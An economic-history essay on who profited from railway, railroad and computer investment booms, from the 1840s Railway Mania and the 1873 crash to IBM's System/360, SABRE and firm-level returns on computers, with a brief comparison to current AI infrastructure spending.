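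Share prices started falling almost two years before dividends did. They peaked on 8 August 1845 and crashed that October, as the number of planned railways became clear and news of the potato blight spread. Campbell's price index for established railways fell from 1,717 at the peak to 734 at the end of 1850. An investment of £100 spread across these companies at the peak would have been worth £43 by then, or £56 with every dividend reinvested. At 5 percent a year, £56 would take about another 12 years to grow back to £100.

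Investors who also bought shares in the new lines did worse. The index of all railway shares fell from 1,984 to 673 by April 1850, reducing £100 of shares to £34, excluding dividends. Over almost the same period, £100 invested in a sample of the largest non-railway companies, such as the Bank of England, fell only to £97.

Investors who put £100 into established railways in January 1843, before the boom, and reinvested their dividends had £107 by the end of 1850. The same investment in the non-railway companies would have grown to £157.

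Experienced people with a great deal of money agreed to finance the new lines, according to Campbell and Turner's study of two lists of subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. The top 4 percent of subscribers had pledged half of the capital, and many of them were merchants or gentlemen who invested in several railways. Women and clergymen had pledged only 1.2 percent, although popular accounts describe the losers as widows, clergymen and other amateurs. The lists don't show who held the shares when prices fell, because subscribers could sell to less experienced buyers.

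### Fraud, over-expansion and foresight

Many Victorians blamed fraud for the lower returns. Investigations in 1849 revealed that George Hudson, who controlled several railways and was the most powerful man in the industry, had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. A year earlier the pamphleteer Arthur Smith had claimed that railways made no profit at all and paid dividends out of the money investors put in. If Smith had been right, dividends would have stopped when the new money did. Odlyzko points out that companies had almost finished raising capital by the early 1850s, and the major lines still paid dividends, though lower ones. Construction costs also didn't fall after the crash, even though investors and accountants were watching the directors much more closely. He concludes that the main problem was the rapid building of lines that cost too much and earned too little.

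Misleading accounts could hide the problem for a while, even without outright theft. Odlyzko gives the example of a railway with 100 miles of track that is building another 200. Shares issued to fund a branch earn no dividend until the whole branch is open. When 250 miles are in service, the company may use the profit from all of them to pay dividends on the capital that built only 150. If the railway earns 3 percent on the cost of its working track, it can pay those shareholders 5 percent. The dividend has to drop once the remaining branches fully open and their shares qualify too. Such arrangements, which some shareholders openly approved, may account for part of the peak in dividends in 1847, two years after share prices began to fall.

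*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) argues that investors could have foreseen the fall, because trustworthy figures available at the time showed there would be too little demand for the new railways. The industry's revenue was £6.2 million in the year to June 1845. By Odlyzko's estimate, investors were implicitly counting on £30 million to £50 million by 1850. Revenue would have had to grow by 37 to 52 percent a year for five years, when it had just grown by 22 percent in a very good year. At the top of the range, railways would have taken in a tenth of Britain's GDP. Actual receipts in 1850 were about £12.4 million. *The Economist* and *The Times* both published warnings in 1845, while the railway press encouraged people to buy.

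Campbell partly defends the investors. He compared the dividend yields (yearly dividend divided by share price) of established railways with those of 22 large companies in other industries, for each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. A low yield, like a high price-earnings ratio, can be reasonable if growth follows. On yields alone, railway shares looked too expensive in 80 of the weeks. When Campbell allowed for each company's actual dividend growth over the next two years, they no longer looked too expensive in any of those weeks. When he allowed for six years of growth instead, they looked too expensive in 41 weeks.

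He calls this "myopic rationality". Investors predicted the next year or two well and priced railways like other shares on that basis, but they missed the longer decline. It was hard to foresee, because most companies had paid dividends for only a few years, nobody could know in early 1845 how many lines Parliament would approve, and the blight arrived without warning. The timing of the crash supports his explanation, since prices fell just as the large number of new proposals became visible.

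Campbell and Odlyzko agree that investors misjudged the long run, but they use different evidence to assess whether the mistake was avoidable. Campbell's main test covers established companies that paid dividends. It reveals little about the new railways, which had no dividends to forecast, although he finds that their shares were cheaper relative to par. Odlyzko's calculation covers the revenue of the whole industry, and it most weakens the case for the new lines, whose promoters expected more traffic than the country could supply. Campbell's test also uses the dividends of 1846 and 1847 as paid. If accounting tricks inflated some of them, investors correctly predicted payments that the business hadn't fully earned. His results make it plausible that a buyer of shares in an old railway in 1844 acted reasonably, but they are weaker evidence that people who subscribed to new lines in the autumn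 of 1845 did.

### Profits and share prices to 1912

Railway building continued after the losses of the 1840s. Another mania in the 1860s added about as much mileage as the first, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022).

*How Good Was the Profitability of British Railways, 1870-1912?* (Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, 2008) covers 15 companies that ran about three quarters of the network. It calculates return on capital by dividing each year's profit from traffic by the total the companies had spent on their lines. The return averaged 5.6 percent in the early 1870s, fell to 4.5 percent in the early 1900s, and was 4.6 percent around 1910.

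To judge whether that was enough, they estimated what investors would have required. Safe government bonds paid about 2.5 percent. They added 1.5 points for the risk of lending to a railway, making 4.0 percent, and 4 points for the risk of owning its shares, making 6.5 percent. With 30 percent of the capital borrowed, the required return was 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.7 × 6.5, or 5.75 percent. After the mid-1870s only the Taff Vale Railway, in south Wales, earned that much. The result depends on the premium for shares, which nobody can observe directly. If investors had wanted only 2 points instead of 4, the required return would have been 4.35 percent, and the industry as a whole would have earned it in most years.

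Earlier estimates made the decline look much worse because some companies had increased their recorded capital without raising money. In 1897 and 1898 the Midland Railway exchanged its old securities for new ones with a higher face value. Its nominal capital rose from £100 million to £168 million, but less than £5 million of the increase was real investment. Its return in the early 1900s was about 2.4 percent of the inflated figure, but about 4.6 percent of what it had spent.

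Poor management explains some of the weakness in returns. Mitchell and colleagues used estimates of how far each company's costs exceeded the lowest feasible level. In 1897 the excess ranged from 2.5 percent at the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway to 29.5 percent at the Taff Vale, which was still highly profitable. Eliminating wasteful running costs would have raised the average return by 0.6 percentage points. Eliminating both these and wasteful capital spending would have raised it by 1.2 points, enough to restore nearly every company's return to its level of the early 1870s. By 1910 the companies had removed much of the waste, and better control of running costs would have added only 0.3 points. Meanwhile, regulation had raised their costs and kept them from increasing freight charges.

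In the 1840s, competition pushed fares down and encouraged companies to build too much. By the 1890s, competition had become weak, and Mitchell and colleagues think this helped managers get away with high costs.

From 1870 to 1897 ordinary railway shares returned a little over 7 percent a year after inflation, even though the companies' return on capital was falling. Buyers had become willing to accept a lower yield, which fell from an average of 3.7 percent in the late 1870s to 2.8 percent in the late 1890s. For a share paying the same dividend, that drop raises the price by about a third. The higher prices left later buyers vulnerable to losses, and from 1898 to 1913 the shares lost about 1.7 percent a year after inflation, with dividends included. Government bonds lost slightly more, but the bonds of foreign railways returned 3.4 percent a year.

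### Why customers gained more than owners

The economic historian G. R. Hawke estimated that railways in England and Wales earned a social return of 15 to 20 percent a year between 1830 and 1870. Over much of that time, their owners received dividends of 3 to 5 percent. The social return can be higher than the dividends because it also counts what customers saved by not using canals, carts and coaches.

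Freight customers could gain about three times as much from a railway as the people who financed it. Mitchell and colleagues use an estimate that other transport cost 2.64 times as much as rail. A trader who paid a railway £1 to move a load, and would otherwise have used other transport, therefore saved £1.64. The railway spent about half of that £1 on running costs, leaving roughly 50 pence for everyone who had financed the line.

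Mitchell and colleagues estimated the total gains from the railways in 1890. Passengers saved £68.6 million in money and time, and freight customers saved £72.8 million. The railways made £31.5 million from traffic, on total capital spending of £603.8 million. The private return was therefore 5.2 percent and the social return 28.6 percent. Owners received about 18 percent of the total gain and customers 82 percent. This estimate isn't directly comparable with Hawke's, because it covers a single later year and estimates passengers' savings differently. It also depends on assumptions about what people would have paid for slower transport without railways.

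These averages don't show that every line was worth building. The first railway between two towns replaces the coach and the canal, and saves its customers a great deal. A second one beside it mainly takes traffic from the first, yet the country has paid for another set of track and stations. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the social return on the Great Central Railway's extension to London, opened in 1899, may have been too low. Odlyzko estimates that investors in the Railway Mania lost about a third of the money they spent, and thinks society lost only part of that.

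Railways could keep producing these benefits for a very long time. Many of the tunnels, cuttings and embankments were still in use after 1950, so even a line that earned 3 percent a year could eventually return its cost, even if that took two generations.

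## American railroads: borrowed money, early traffic and the crash of 1873

British railway companies raised most of the money for their early lines from shareholders, who received a smaller dividend when profits fell. American companies depended much more on lenders. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, reports that bonds paid for more than three quarters of the railroad building that followed the Civil War. A bond pays fixed interest on fixed dates, and a company that misses a payment can lose its line to its creditors. American railroads therefore needed enough early traffic to cover their interest payments.

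### Whether the railroads came before the traffic

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1939 that promoters had built many Midwestern and western lines "ahead of demand". A line is built ahead of demand if, when it opens, no price would bring in enough to cover its costs, including a normal return on the investment. It then loses money until low charges attract enough farmers and businesses to the district. Schumpeter thought the promoters of such lines relied on subsidies and sales of securities of doubtful value.

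Albert Fishlow tested this claim in a 1965 book on railroads before the Civil War began in 1861. Duran (2010), in *Was the first transcontinental railroad expected to be profitable?*, describes the three signs Fishlow looked for in the Midwest. If companies had built ahead of demand, investors would have expected losses, so the lines would have needed subsidies. Profits would have started low and risen as settlers arrived, and the lines would have run through districts with too few people to support them.

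Fishlow found little evidence of any of this. Subsidies were small compared with total investment, and in Indiana local aid provided less than 4 percent of the funds. Western lines earned between 5.6 and 7.2 percent of their construction cost, about as much as eastern lines, because they had built cheaply to suit lighter traffic. Several earned high profits from the start and lower ones later, so their investors did not have to wait long for a normal return. Construction also followed the farms, moving from Ohio in the early 1850s to Wisconsin and Iowa at the end of the decade. In 1860, half of Wisconsin's track lay in Milwaukee and the seven counties that grew the most wheat, which together made up a tenth of the state.

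Fishlow concluded that the railroads as a group created their own traffic, but that individual companies seldom had to wait for it. Farmers saw the network approaching and settled ahead of it, and some sold their land at a higher price once the trains came. He thought that only the lines to the far West might fit Schumpeter's description. Jeremy Atack and colleagues later tested county data with newer statistical methods. They also found that railroads had little effect on how densely people settled the Midwest, although they did increase the share of people living in towns.

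### What the land-grant railroads earned

The federal government encouraged western railroads by giving companies alternate squares of land along their routes, which they could sell. It also lent money to the Union Pacific and the Central Pacific, whose tracks met in 1869 to form the first transcontinental line.

In a 1960 study of the Union Pacific, Robert Fogel divided each year's net earnings by the total spent on construction. By this measure the private return rose from 4.2 percent in 1870 to 17.5 percent in 1879, and averaged 11.6 percent. Adding the estimated gains to producers in the region gave a social return of 29.9 percent. The ten yearly private returns add up to 116 percent, so earnings had roughly repaid the construction cost, leaving out interest, by early 1879, about 14 years after work began. If a railroad with the same earnings had borrowed its whole cost at 6 percent,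 it couldn't have covered the interest from its earnings in 1870.

Fogel called the Union Pacific "premature by mistake" because private investors had wrongly expected it to be unprofitable. Duran disputes that they expected this. The promoters' reports of expected traffic and costs and his own simulation of the decision to build both pointed to a profit.

Mercer (1970), in *Rates of Return for Land-Grant Railroads*, objected that Fogel's average of yearly ratios did not reflect when investors spent their money and when they got it back. Mercer instead discounted the yearly receipts, as in the break-even rule, to find the return over a railroad's whole life. His calculation for the Central Pacific and the lines it operated covered 1863 to 1889, by which time much of the original track and equipment would have worn out. He also pointed out that Fogel's social return omitted the gains to passengers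 and long-distance shippers, as well as the cost to the public of letting the company postpone interest on its federal loan.

Parman (2018), in *The Transportation Revolution*, lists private returns without government aid for the six American systems that Mercer studied. The table adds the years in which each system made its original investment, according to Mercer (1972), in *Taxpayers or Investors*:

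| System | Original investment | Private return without aid | Return available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Pacific | 1863–1889 | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Union Pacific | 1864–1889 | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Great Northern | 1879–1900 | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Northern Pacific | 1870–1900 | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Santa Fe | 1869–1900 | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| Texas and Pacific | 1872–1900 | 2.2% | 7.7% |

Three of the six lines earned more than investors could have made elsewhere. The two pioneer lines made some profit from the beginning, but even they took several years to reach a normal return, so they fit Schumpeter's account better than Fishlow's Midwestern lines do.

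The exact figures are uncertain. Fleisig (1975), in *The Central Pacific Railroad and the Railroad Land Grant Controversy*, quotes earlier estimates by Mercer that put the Central Pacific's private return at 12.9 percent without the land grant and 14.1 percent with it. Mercer's preferred estimate of the railroad's social return was 24.1 percent, but other assumptions gave results from 12.7 to 35.2 percent. The Spatial History Project's *Railroaded* argues that both pioneer companies could make money as regional railroads but not as a route across the continent. It adds that their books were too corrupt to support a definite conclusion about either.

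### Profits from building the line

Construction costs are especially hard to establish because promoters often owned the firm that built the railroad. As directors of the railroad company, they could pay their own firm far more than the work cost.

The Union Pacific's promoters owned a contractor called Crédit Mobilier. A congressional committee found in 1873 that the railroad had paid about $93.5 million for work that cost the contractor about $50 million. The railroad paid much of this in shares and bonds, so the contractor's profit depended on their market price. Stanford University puts the profit at $42.8 million with the securities at face value and $11.9 million at discounted prices. Fogel estimated it at $13 million to $16.5 million, on an average investment of $2.7 million.

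Fogel considered this profit reasonable for the risk. He inferred from the price promoters expected for the railroad's bonds that the public saw a 72 percent chance of failure. He thought the danger had largely passed by late 1867, when the bonds began to sell well, because engineers had found an easy way over the Rocky Mountains. Duran doubts that we can infer so much about this one risk from the bond market. The Central Pacific's engineers had known their mountain route since 1862, yet its bonds also sold slowly until late 1867. The law had restricted early sales of both companies' bonds, and the Civil War and the slump after it had discouraged investment in general.

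The Central Pacific's four promoters put in about $60,000 of their own money at the start. Fleisig calculates that they earned between 90 and 493 percent a year on it. The lowest figure assumes that they invested everything in 1861, received nothing until 1869 and ended up with worthless shares. Even at that rate, $60,000 would grow to about $10 million in eight years. These returns are so high because lenders and the government supplied nearly all the capital.

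On the California and Oregon, another of the promoters' railroads, bondholders came to bear the risk. Mercer reports that the promoters' construction firm received $20,000 in gold and $20,000 in the railroad's bonds for every mile, while the work cost about $20,000. The gold covered the cost, and the promoters could sell the bonds for a profit later, though there was no market for them at first. Interest on the bonds at 6 percent would have been $1,200 a mile each year, equal to all of a line's earnings if it returned 6 percent on its true cost. The promoters were paid once the track was laid, but whoever bought the bonds depended on future traffic for their return.

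### How debt turned slow payback into failure

Suppose a railroad costs $10 million and raises $7.5 million by selling bonds at 7 percent interest, so it owes $525,000 in interest a year. It earns $200,000 in the first year, and its earnings rise by $100,000 a year as more people settle in the district. Without debt, the owners would recover their outlay in about 13 years. With the bonds, the company falls $325,000 short of its interest in the first year and $700,000 short over the first four years. It could pay its interest from the fifth year, but only if someone lends it enough to cover the shortfall until then.

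If nobody does, the company defaults. Suppose the creditors sell the line after a year for $4 million. The original shareholders lose their $2.5 million, and the bondholders recover 53 cents on the dollar. The new owners earn back their purchase price in about seven years. The railroad has the same track and traffic as before, so its customers may hardly notice the sale.

The Northern Pacific, planned to run from Lake Superior to Puget Sound on the Pacific coast, ran out of lenders before it was complete. Its sponsor was Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, who had sold $2 billion of government bonds to the public during the Civil War. Cooke promised to raise $100 million for the railroad, but by the beginning of 1873 he had raised $14 million, and workers had laid less than a third of the track.

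Investors had reasons to hold back. The country's network had grown from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and by the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies paid dividends. The Franco-Prussian War had unsettled the European markets that supplied much of the capital. The Rothschilds, who ran the world's largest bank, would sell American railroad bonds only if the US government guaranteed them.

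Cooke began to lend the railroad his bank's deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time. On 18 September 1873 the large New York banks refused to lend him more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Investors sold railroad bonds of all kinds, so other companies couldn't borrow either. Within two years, according to Ahamed, a third of the country's railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, and construction of new lines had almost ceased.

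Ahamed attributes the industry's weakness to duplicated lines and to building in thinly populated states such as Illinois and Wisconsin. Duplication is the more convincing explanation. Fishlow found plenty of traffic in those states in the 1850s, and the economic historian Knick Harley found that settlement also preceded the railroads in the Midwestern boom of about 1871.

The Northern Pacific eventually earned a below-normal return of 6.3 percent over three decades. An owner without debts could have accepted that, but Cooke needed cash within weeks.

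The Great Northern grew out of a failed line, the St. Paul and Pacific, which creditors had foreclosed on. A new company took over in 1879, and Mercer's investment figures for the system start that year. The system's 8.7 percent return may therefore reflect little of what the first investors lost.

Government help could make the debt problem worse. Carlos and Lewis (1992), in *The Profitability of Early Canadian Railroads*, studied two lines built in the 1850s, the Grand Trunk and the Great Western. Shareholders had expected returns of 11 to 15 percent, but both lines earned less than the market rate, with or without government aid. The province of Canada had guaranteed some of the Grand Trunk's bonds, which made borrowing easier and, Carlos and Lewis suggest, encouraged the company to take on too much debt. They estimate that the social return was above the market rate for the Great Western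 and below it for the Grand Trunk, though they warn that their method biases the Grand Trunk figure downwards.

### Rate wars, pools and mergers

A railroad is expensive to build, but carrying one more load on it costs little. Suppose carrying an extra ton between two cities costs a company $2 in fuel and wages, or $5 including the ton's share of interest and upkeep. If the company has the only line, it can charge $5 or more. If a second company opens a parallel line and offers $4.50, the first does better to charge $4 than to lose the freight, because $4 still leaves $2 towards its interest. Each company has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to $2, at which point neither can pay its bondholders.

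Bankruptcy didn't necessarily end such a contest, because the track was still there and a company that had stopped paying interest could keep running trains at any price above $2. The Illinois State Museum's *Development of Early Transportation Systems in the United States* describes long rate wars in the 1870s that pushed many charges to their lowest level yet. It also attributes the decade's bankruptcies to hostile laws and a loss of public confidence, so price competition was only one cause.

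Railroads tried to stop the price wars by pooling. The companies on a route agreed on a price and divided the traffic or revenue in fixed shares, so each gained much less by taking a rival's customers. But any member that thought its share too small could leave and cut its price. According to *The Progressive Era*, a history from the libertarian Mises Institute, railroads were the first American industry to attempt large cartels.

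Cartels also affected when companies built. Harley's 1982 study, which Duran summarises, drew on the Iowa Pool, an agreement among railroads that crossed Iowa. A line that opens too early may still pay on average over 15 years, but it earns more if its owner waits until traffic covers the cost from the first day. When few companies competed near a new district, they could agree to wait. But as traffic approached that level, the first company to build there would gain a lasting advantage, because it could extend its network cheaply from its own track. One company would break the agreement and the others would race to catch up. In Kansas, companies built slowly for years, then built almost all the remaining track within a few years, earlier than Harley's model of a cartel predicted.

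Merger was a more durable solution, because a company that owns both lines has no reason to undercut itself. Mercer counts 47 railroad companies that joined the Union Pacific system, 36 that joined the Northern Pacific and 30 that joined the Santa Fe. Those counts include leased and subsidiary lines, many of which extended the network rather than competing with it. A merger also couldn't stop a newcomer from building another parallel line.

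### Ahamed's comparison with AI

Ahamed, a financial historian and former investment manager, thinks AI companies are repeating much of this. In June 2026 he cited projections that they would spend $800 billion to $1 trillion a year on infrastructure, or 2 to 3 percent of GDP, compared with an average of about 2.5 percent for railroads in the 1870s and 1880s. Each company may suspect that the industry is building too much, but it spends anyway because it expects enormous rewards if it is among the winners.

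He also expects lenders to become less willing to lend, as they did before 1873, for reasons that have little to do with the technology. He compares the Franco-Prussian War with the war in the Middle East, which has raised long-term interest rates and may reduce the supply of capital from the Gulf. He argues that if an AI start-up then ran out of money, investors could lose confidence in the others, as they did after Cooke's bank closed.

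Unlike most railroads of the 1870s, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have paid for much of their building with profits from established businesses. Ahamed accepts that this reassured most investors until recently, but says spending plans have grown so much that even the largest companies now borrow to supplement their own funds.

The objection still holds for defaults. A company that builds with its own profits owes no interest and can wait for customers, like the debt-free railroad in the example. Its shareholders can still earn a poor return on money the company could have paid them as dividends. So self-financing makes a crash like that of 1873 less likely, but it doesn't make the investment more profitable. How far it protects the industry depends on how much the companies have borrowed, and Ahamed's article gives no figure for that.

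Ahamed doesn't expect a crash to end investment in AI. Railroad building recovered after 1873 and boomed twice more, around 1881 and 1893, and each boom ended in a bust. The new owners of a failed railroad had time to wait for customers, because by Mercer's estimate its track lasted about 10 years, its locomotives and cars 20, and its structures 50. The buyer of a failed data centre would have to find customers before its chips became outdated.

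## Computers: profits for makers and slow gains for users

Railway tunnels and embankments lasted for generations, but a new computer could make an old one obsolete within a few years. International Business Machines (IBM) carried much of that risk for its customers by renting out most of its mainframes, the large computers that handled a company's accounts and records. Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM from 1956 to 1971, recalled in Fortune's *The Greatest Capitalist in History* (1987) that in the 1950s the company recovered the cost of its rental machines over six years.

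Renting out computers brought IBM a steady income but made growth expensive. If a maker rents out 1,000 new machines every year, and each costs $60,000 to build and brings in $10,000 a year, each machine pays for itself in six years. In the first year the maker spends $60 million and collects $10 million. Yearly income catches up with yearly spending only in the sixth year, after a total shortfall of $150 million. The business breaks even after eleven years, provided customers keep the oldest machines that long. Watson's father, who ran the company before him, hated debt, and the two had their worst arguments over how to finance IBM's growth.

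### IBM's $5 billion outlay

In 1961 IBM held about two-thirds of the American computer market, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*. But it sold several families of machines that could not run one another's programs, so a customer who outgrew a small computer had to rewrite its software for a larger one. In January 1962 IBM's managers approved a single family, the System/360, whose models would all run the same programs. The company announced it in April 1964 and shipped the first machine a year later.

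IBM puts the cost at $5 billion over four years, about twice its revenue in 1962. It originally planned to spend $675 million on factories, hardware and software, according to AIwire (2014). The two figures probably don't cover the same things, because the larger one seems to include machines that IBM built to rent out. But the software was harder to write than IBM had expected, and customers waited until 1968 for a stable version of the operating system.

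IBM's account of the project describes the gamble as paying off "almost immediately" and cites more than 1,000 orders in the first month. Orders are evidence of demand, but a rented machine brings in its money over years. Company-wide earnings give a rough idea of how long IBM had to wait. The figures below come from IBM's own chronology up to 1969, from IBM (2003) for 1970 and from Invention & Technology's *The Ancient History of System/360* for 1971:

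| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Net earnings ($ billion) | Total net earnings since start of 1965 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 3.23 | 0.43 | |
| 1965 | 3.57 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 1966 | 4.24 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| 1967 | 5.34 | 0.65 | 1.7 |
| 1968 | 6.88 | 0.87 | 2.5 |
| 1969 | 7.19 | 0.93 | 3.5 |
| 1970 | 7.50 | 1.01 | 4.5 |
| 1971 | 8.3 | 1.1 | 5.6 |

The total passed $5 billion in 1971, nine years after the decision and six after the first delivery. The 360's own payback time may have been shorter or longer. The earnings include profit from typewriters and older computers, which makes the payback look faster. But IBM had already deducted depreciation and research costs from them, so comparing them with the full outlay counts some costs twice and makes the payback look slower.

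Another approach is to count only IBM's earnings above their 1964 level, which add up to about $2.6 billion by 1971. This approach is probably too strict, because IBM's profits might well have fallen if it had kept selling its old machines. The 360's exact payback date is unknown, but a wait of several years is much more plausible than an immediate payoff.

IBM's net earnings stayed between 12 and 14 percent of revenue throughout, so its profits grew because it sold and rented more. It still needed outside money to help pay for this growth, and issued 1.3 million new shares in 1966.

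### Why customers stayed with IBM

The 360 made it cheap for customers to move to a bigger IBM computer, but switching to another maker's was still expensive. Suppose a company rents an IBM machine for $500,000 a year, and a competitor offers an equally good one for $400,000. If rewriting programs and retraining staff costs $600,000, the company would need six years to recover that money, and by then both machines may be obsolete. The competitor would have to cut its rent to $200,000 for the company to recover it in two years. The cost of switching also rises with each new program the company writes for the IBM machine.

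Honeywell had found a way around this before the 360 appeared, by selling a computer that cost less than IBM's popular 1401 and came with a software tool for running the 1401's programs. The electronics company RCA later tried something similar with its Spectra 70 series, which could handle some of the 360's instructions and software. But differences between the operating systems made it hard to transfer programs, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on September 17th*.

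Watson gave more credit to IBM's sales force and the help its staff gave customers. He had a reason to play down customers' dependence on IBM, because the Justice Department had sued the company in 1969 for trying to monopolise the industry (it withdrew the case 13 years later). But the two explanations are compatible. Few people in the 1950s knew how to run a computer, so a customer who left IBM would have lost experienced help as well as working programs.

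The 360's profits declined slowly by the standards of the computer industry. In 1989, 25 years after the announcement, products based on its design and later extensions still brought in more than half of IBM's revenue. But other companies took part of the profit. From the late 1960s, leasing companies bought IBM computers and rented them out at lower rates than IBM's, and new manufacturers sold disk drives and memory that worked with them. Gene Amdahl, one of the 360's chief designers, left IBM in 1970 and founded a company that made compatible computers, so customers could switch to them without rewriting their programs.

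### The losses of General Electric, RCA and Xerox

In the mid-1950s RCA was twice as big as IBM, and General Electric (GE) was six times as big. Watson feared both companies, but both failed in computers. GE tried to compete with IBM's 360 but decided the cost was too great and sold its computer division to Honeywell in 1970, according to the Computer History Museum's *General Electric Company (GE)*. RCA left the business in 1971 after losing $490 million, a little under half of IBM's net earnings that year.

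GE may have given up on computers just as its investment was becoming profitable. In May 1970, a company newsletter (General Electric, 1970) reported that its French computer affiliate had made a profit in 1969, after four years of losses. Its Italian affiliate had more than doubled its profit, though only to 1.3 percent of revenue. But IBM introduced the 360's successor in 1970, so GE would have had to pay for another generation of machines to keep competing. Its head office had little patience for that. In *The Rise and Fall of the General Electric Corporation Computer Department*, Lee (1995) describes how the computer managers had long been losing support because they didn't produce quick profits.

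Xerox made the same mistake in 1969, when it paid more than $950 million in shares for a computer maker. When it decided to stop making mainframes in 1975, it expected closing the business to cost another $84.4 million, as Time's *Xerox Drops Computers* reported. Judging mainframes by IBM alone would therefore greatly overstate what investors earned from them. Demand for computers kept growing, but most of the profit went to the company whose machines already ran customers' programs.

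### How personal computers moved the profit to suppliers

IBM lost that advantage in personal computers. It bought the processor for its first model from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft so that it could launch quickly in 1981, and both suppliers remained free to sell to others. Compaq and many other companies soon made computers that ran the same programs. Customers could switch manufacturers without rewriting their programs, but they still needed an Intel-type processor and Microsoft's software.

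Suppose a personal computer sells for $2,000. The assembler pays $300 for the processor, $50 for the operating system and $1,400 for other parts and labour, which leaves $250. Ten competitors can buy the same parts, so the price falls to $1,800. The assembler now keeps $50, the buyer saves $200, and the suppliers of the processor and the operating system still receive a combined $350.

The companies' 1998 accounts show the same pattern. IBM's personal-computer business lost almost $1 billion that year, while Intel earned about $6 billion and Microsoft about $4.5 billion. Dell, an unusually efficient assembler that kept very few parts in stock, still made a profit of about 8 percent of revenue, compared with 23 percent for Intel and about 30 percent for Microsoft.

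In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) studied 30 years of the industry and explained such shifts as competition between platforms rather than firms. A platform is a set of compatible parts, such as the 360 with its software and disk drives, around which buyers and sellers organise their investments. Attacking an established platform directly is very hard, as RCA found. New platforms instead started with new kinds of customers and later challenged the older ones, a pattern Bresnahan and Greenstein call indirect entry. The personal computer first served individuals and small offices that would never have rented a mainframe. Once it became powerful enough, companies could use it for work they had done on larger machines.

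IBM controlled almost every important part of the mainframe platform. Several firms shared the personal-computer platform, and each firm's profits depended on how easily the others could replace it. Assemblers were the easiest to replace. In *The Impact of Competition on Technology Adoption*, Copeland and Shapiro compared assemblers of compatible computers with Apple, which had no rivals on its own platform. The assemblers adopted new technology more often, replaced their products sooner and cut prices more steeply over each product's life. Using a model of the industry, Copeland and Shapiro attribute the faster pace mainly to competition. Buyers got better machines sooner, but assemblers had less time to earn back the cost of each product.

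### SABRE: an airline's investment in a computer

The best-documented early case of a company gaining from a computer is American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE. In the 1950s, the airline's clerks recorded bookings on cards in rotating files, and each booking took about 90 minutes on average to process. Slow records were expensive because planes could leave with unsold seats, or the airline could sell the same seat twice.

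American Airlines and IBM developed the SABRE booking system at a cost of about $40 million. It went into full operation in 1964 and linked about 1,000 ticket desks in 65 American cities. A clerk could now check a flight and sell a seat in seconds. The airline saved clerical work, made fewer mistakes and could sell the last few seats on a flight with less risk of overbooking.

Pan American and Delta quickly ordered similar systems from IBM, which had a strong incentive to sell what it had learned at American Airlines. American had a head start, but within about a decade fast booking was normal for a large airline. Passengers continued to benefit from quicker and more reliable bookings.

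American gained a second advantage by installing SABRE terminals in travel agencies, starting in 1976. United Airlines did the same with its own system, Apollo. Agents usually booked one of the first flights on the screen, and American listed its own flights ahead of its competitors'. It also charged other airlines a fee when an agent booked their flights through SABRE. In 1983 its president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the extra sales from this preferential display were the competitive reason for creating the system.

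Smaller airlines complained that they had to pay their competitors for a bad position on the screen. In November 1984 new federal rules required neutral displays and banned discriminatory booking fees. American kept the fee income but lost the right to favour its own flights on the main display.

The booking records also showed how early different kinds of passengers bought their tickets, so American could decide how many seats to sell cheaply in advance and how many to keep for business travellers who would pay more at the last minute. In 1992 its analysts estimated that this had brought in $1.4 billion over three years. That is 35 times SABRE's original cost, but it came about a quarter of a century after the system started and depended on much additional investment in software and staff. Competitors adopted the method too. In 2000 American's parent company gave its remaining shares in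 Sabre to its own shareholders, making Sabre a separate company that served the whole industry.

SABRE is famous because it succeeded, so it can't show what a typical company gained from its computers.

### What large firms gained, and how long it took

In an early paper, *Is Information Systems Spending Productive?*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt used data on 367 large American firms from 1987 to 1991 and estimated a gross return on computers of more than 50 percent a year. "Gross" means before subtracting the fall in a computer's value. If a computer's earning power shrank by 30 percent a year, a gross return of 50 percent would be a private return of 20 percent under the break-even rule.

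Brynjolfsson and Hitt's later study, *Computing Productivity* (2003), tracked changes within 527 large firms from 1987 to 1994. It subtracts the output growth expected from a firm's extra labour and ordinary equipment, then tests whether the remainder is larger in firms that added more computers. If computers account for 1 percent of a firm's costs and earn only a normal return, 10 percent more computer capital should raise output by about 0.1 percent.

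The gains over one year were consistent with normal returns, but over five to seven years they were up to five times as large, or as much as 0.5 percent in the example. Part of the difference may come from errors in firms' records of their computers, which distort one-year changes more than longer ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's main explanation is that computers produced their full gains only after firms had made other large, slow investments in new procedures and skills.

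The first customers of the System/360 had to make such investments. History of Computer Communications' *The IBM System/360 and the Third Generation of Computing* describes how computing managers had to rewrite nearly all their software, hire and train staff, and run a much more complicated operation. People in the industry called this change "reset to zero". It quotes a wry summary from the time, in which a department ordered its equipment in 1964, installed it in 1965 and 1966, spent 1966 and 1967 converting and learning, and in 1969 delivered what it had promised for 1968. A study comparing such a company's output in 1965 and 1966 would have found the cost of the computer and almost none of the benefit.

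Reorganisation can cost far more than the machines. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on computers and $400,000 on retraining, new software and redesigned jobs, and gains $75,000 a year. The annual return is 75 percent if only the computers are counted, but 15 percent on the whole investment, and payback takes almost seven years instead of 16 months. The large long-run gains that Brynjolfsson and Hitt measured are therefore partly a return on spending that company accounts don't record as investment. Their paper *Beyond Computation* argues that such organisational investments strongly influence what a computer is worth to a firm.

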